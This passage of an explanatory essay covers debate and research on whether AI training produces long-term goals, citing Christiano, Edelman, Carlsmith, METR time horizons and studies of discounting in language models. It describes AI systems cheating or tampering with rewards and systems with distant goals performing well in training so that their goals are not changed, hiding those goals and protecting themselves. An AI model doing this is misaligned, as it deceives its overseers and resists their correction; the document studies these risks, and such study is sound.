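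The same can happen through selection. If 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and cheat whenever they can, while 5% have long-term goals and wait, punishing the cheating favours the 5%. Christiano's "wild guess" in 2022 was a 40% chance of a significant problem with tampering if developers kept using roughly the same methods. Edelman replied that companies suffer much of the harm when their AI cheats, as they do with a dishonest employee, so they have good reason to fix the cause. Another participant expected companies to choose whatever stopped the visible failures.

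Christiano's other mechanism is closer to the 2010 claim. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well in training, because otherwise training would change its goal. A clip machine and a staple machine would then both do exactly what their trainers reward. Among short-term goals, only the goal of getting the reward leads to the same behaviour. AIs with a wide range of long-term goals would thus behave alike during training, and observers couldn't tell from that behaviour which long-term goal an AI has, or whether it has any. Christiano gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem early enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

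We can't tell which goal training will produce from the number of goals that fit. Edelman argued that a system that values the short-term result directly can improve through experience from many training runs, while one that values something distant must first work out, in each run, that performing well serves its goal. He expected valuing the result directly to work better. He also pointed out that short-term systems could still dominate if distant goals appeared only occasionally. Christiano thought even occasional distant goals would be a problem if people couldn't tell which systems had them.

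The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later distinguished goals within a training episode from goals that reach beyond it. An episode is the period over which training directly pressures the system to get good results. For example, someone might ask an AI for a plan to earn a billion dollars legally by the end of next year. The AI may produce an excellent plan, and adapt it as circumstances change, while caring only about the reward for its next answer. It plans a year ahead even though its goal ends with that answer. It has no reason to protect itself until next year, whereas an AI with the same skills that wants the billion dollars does.

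Barak asked whether current training methods practically rule out long-term goals, since they need enormous numbers of examples with quick results. Christiano answered that language models learn a good deal about how the world develops over years by predicting the next word, so a little extra training might be enough to make such a model pursue distant goals. Neither had an experiment that measured how often this happens.

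### What measurements of language models show

Since then, AI systems have become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes estimates of their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

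A model's time horizon measures how long a task it can finish, based on how long the task takes a human, rather than how far into the future its goals extend. A model can finish a two-day task while valuing nothing after its next reward, and a model with a goal for the next century may fail at every task longer than ten minutes. A long time horizon does show that a model has some of the skills it would need to pursue a distant goal, which affects how dangerous such a goal would be.

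Researchers measure patience by asking models to choose between rewards at different dates. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses forced choices between two options that differ in size and delay. This separates the preference from the effort of planning, and each answer is a single word or symbol that researchers can trace to activity inside the model. They fit a discount function to the answers. For example, if a model is indifferent between 17 cents now and 20 cents in three weeks, its weekly discount factor is about 0.95 and its effective horizon is 19 weeks.

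A model's effective horizon is meaningful only if its choices fit a sensible discount function. Raising the later sum should make the model more willing to wait, and lengthening the delay should make it less willing. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this with later payments of about $25, $55 and $85. For most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, the fitted choices didn't follow this pattern. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, often had weaker or less regular trends than the Llama models.

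A model may also choose by predicting what a human would do. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and an earlier payment that fell step by step from 20 cents to 13. When asked how it had decided, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated when a typical human would switch. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but if this one is right, the experiment measured what the model had learned about human impatience and provides little evidence of how it would weigh its own goals.

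These experiments test preferences between dated rewards. They don't test the 2010 claim about how models with different final goals act as those goals move further into the future. To test that claim, researchers could give copies of one model different goals, such as clips and staples, with deadlines of a day, a month or a year, and count how many of their first actions agree. If patience makes goals irrelevant, agreement should approach 100% as the deadline moves away. If agreement depends mainly on the options the environment offers, it should level off below that, as in Turner's example of the hall with two doors. The researchers would also need to offer each copy a free clip or a free staple along the way to check that it was pursuing its goal, because copies that ignored their goals would agree perfectly at every deadline.
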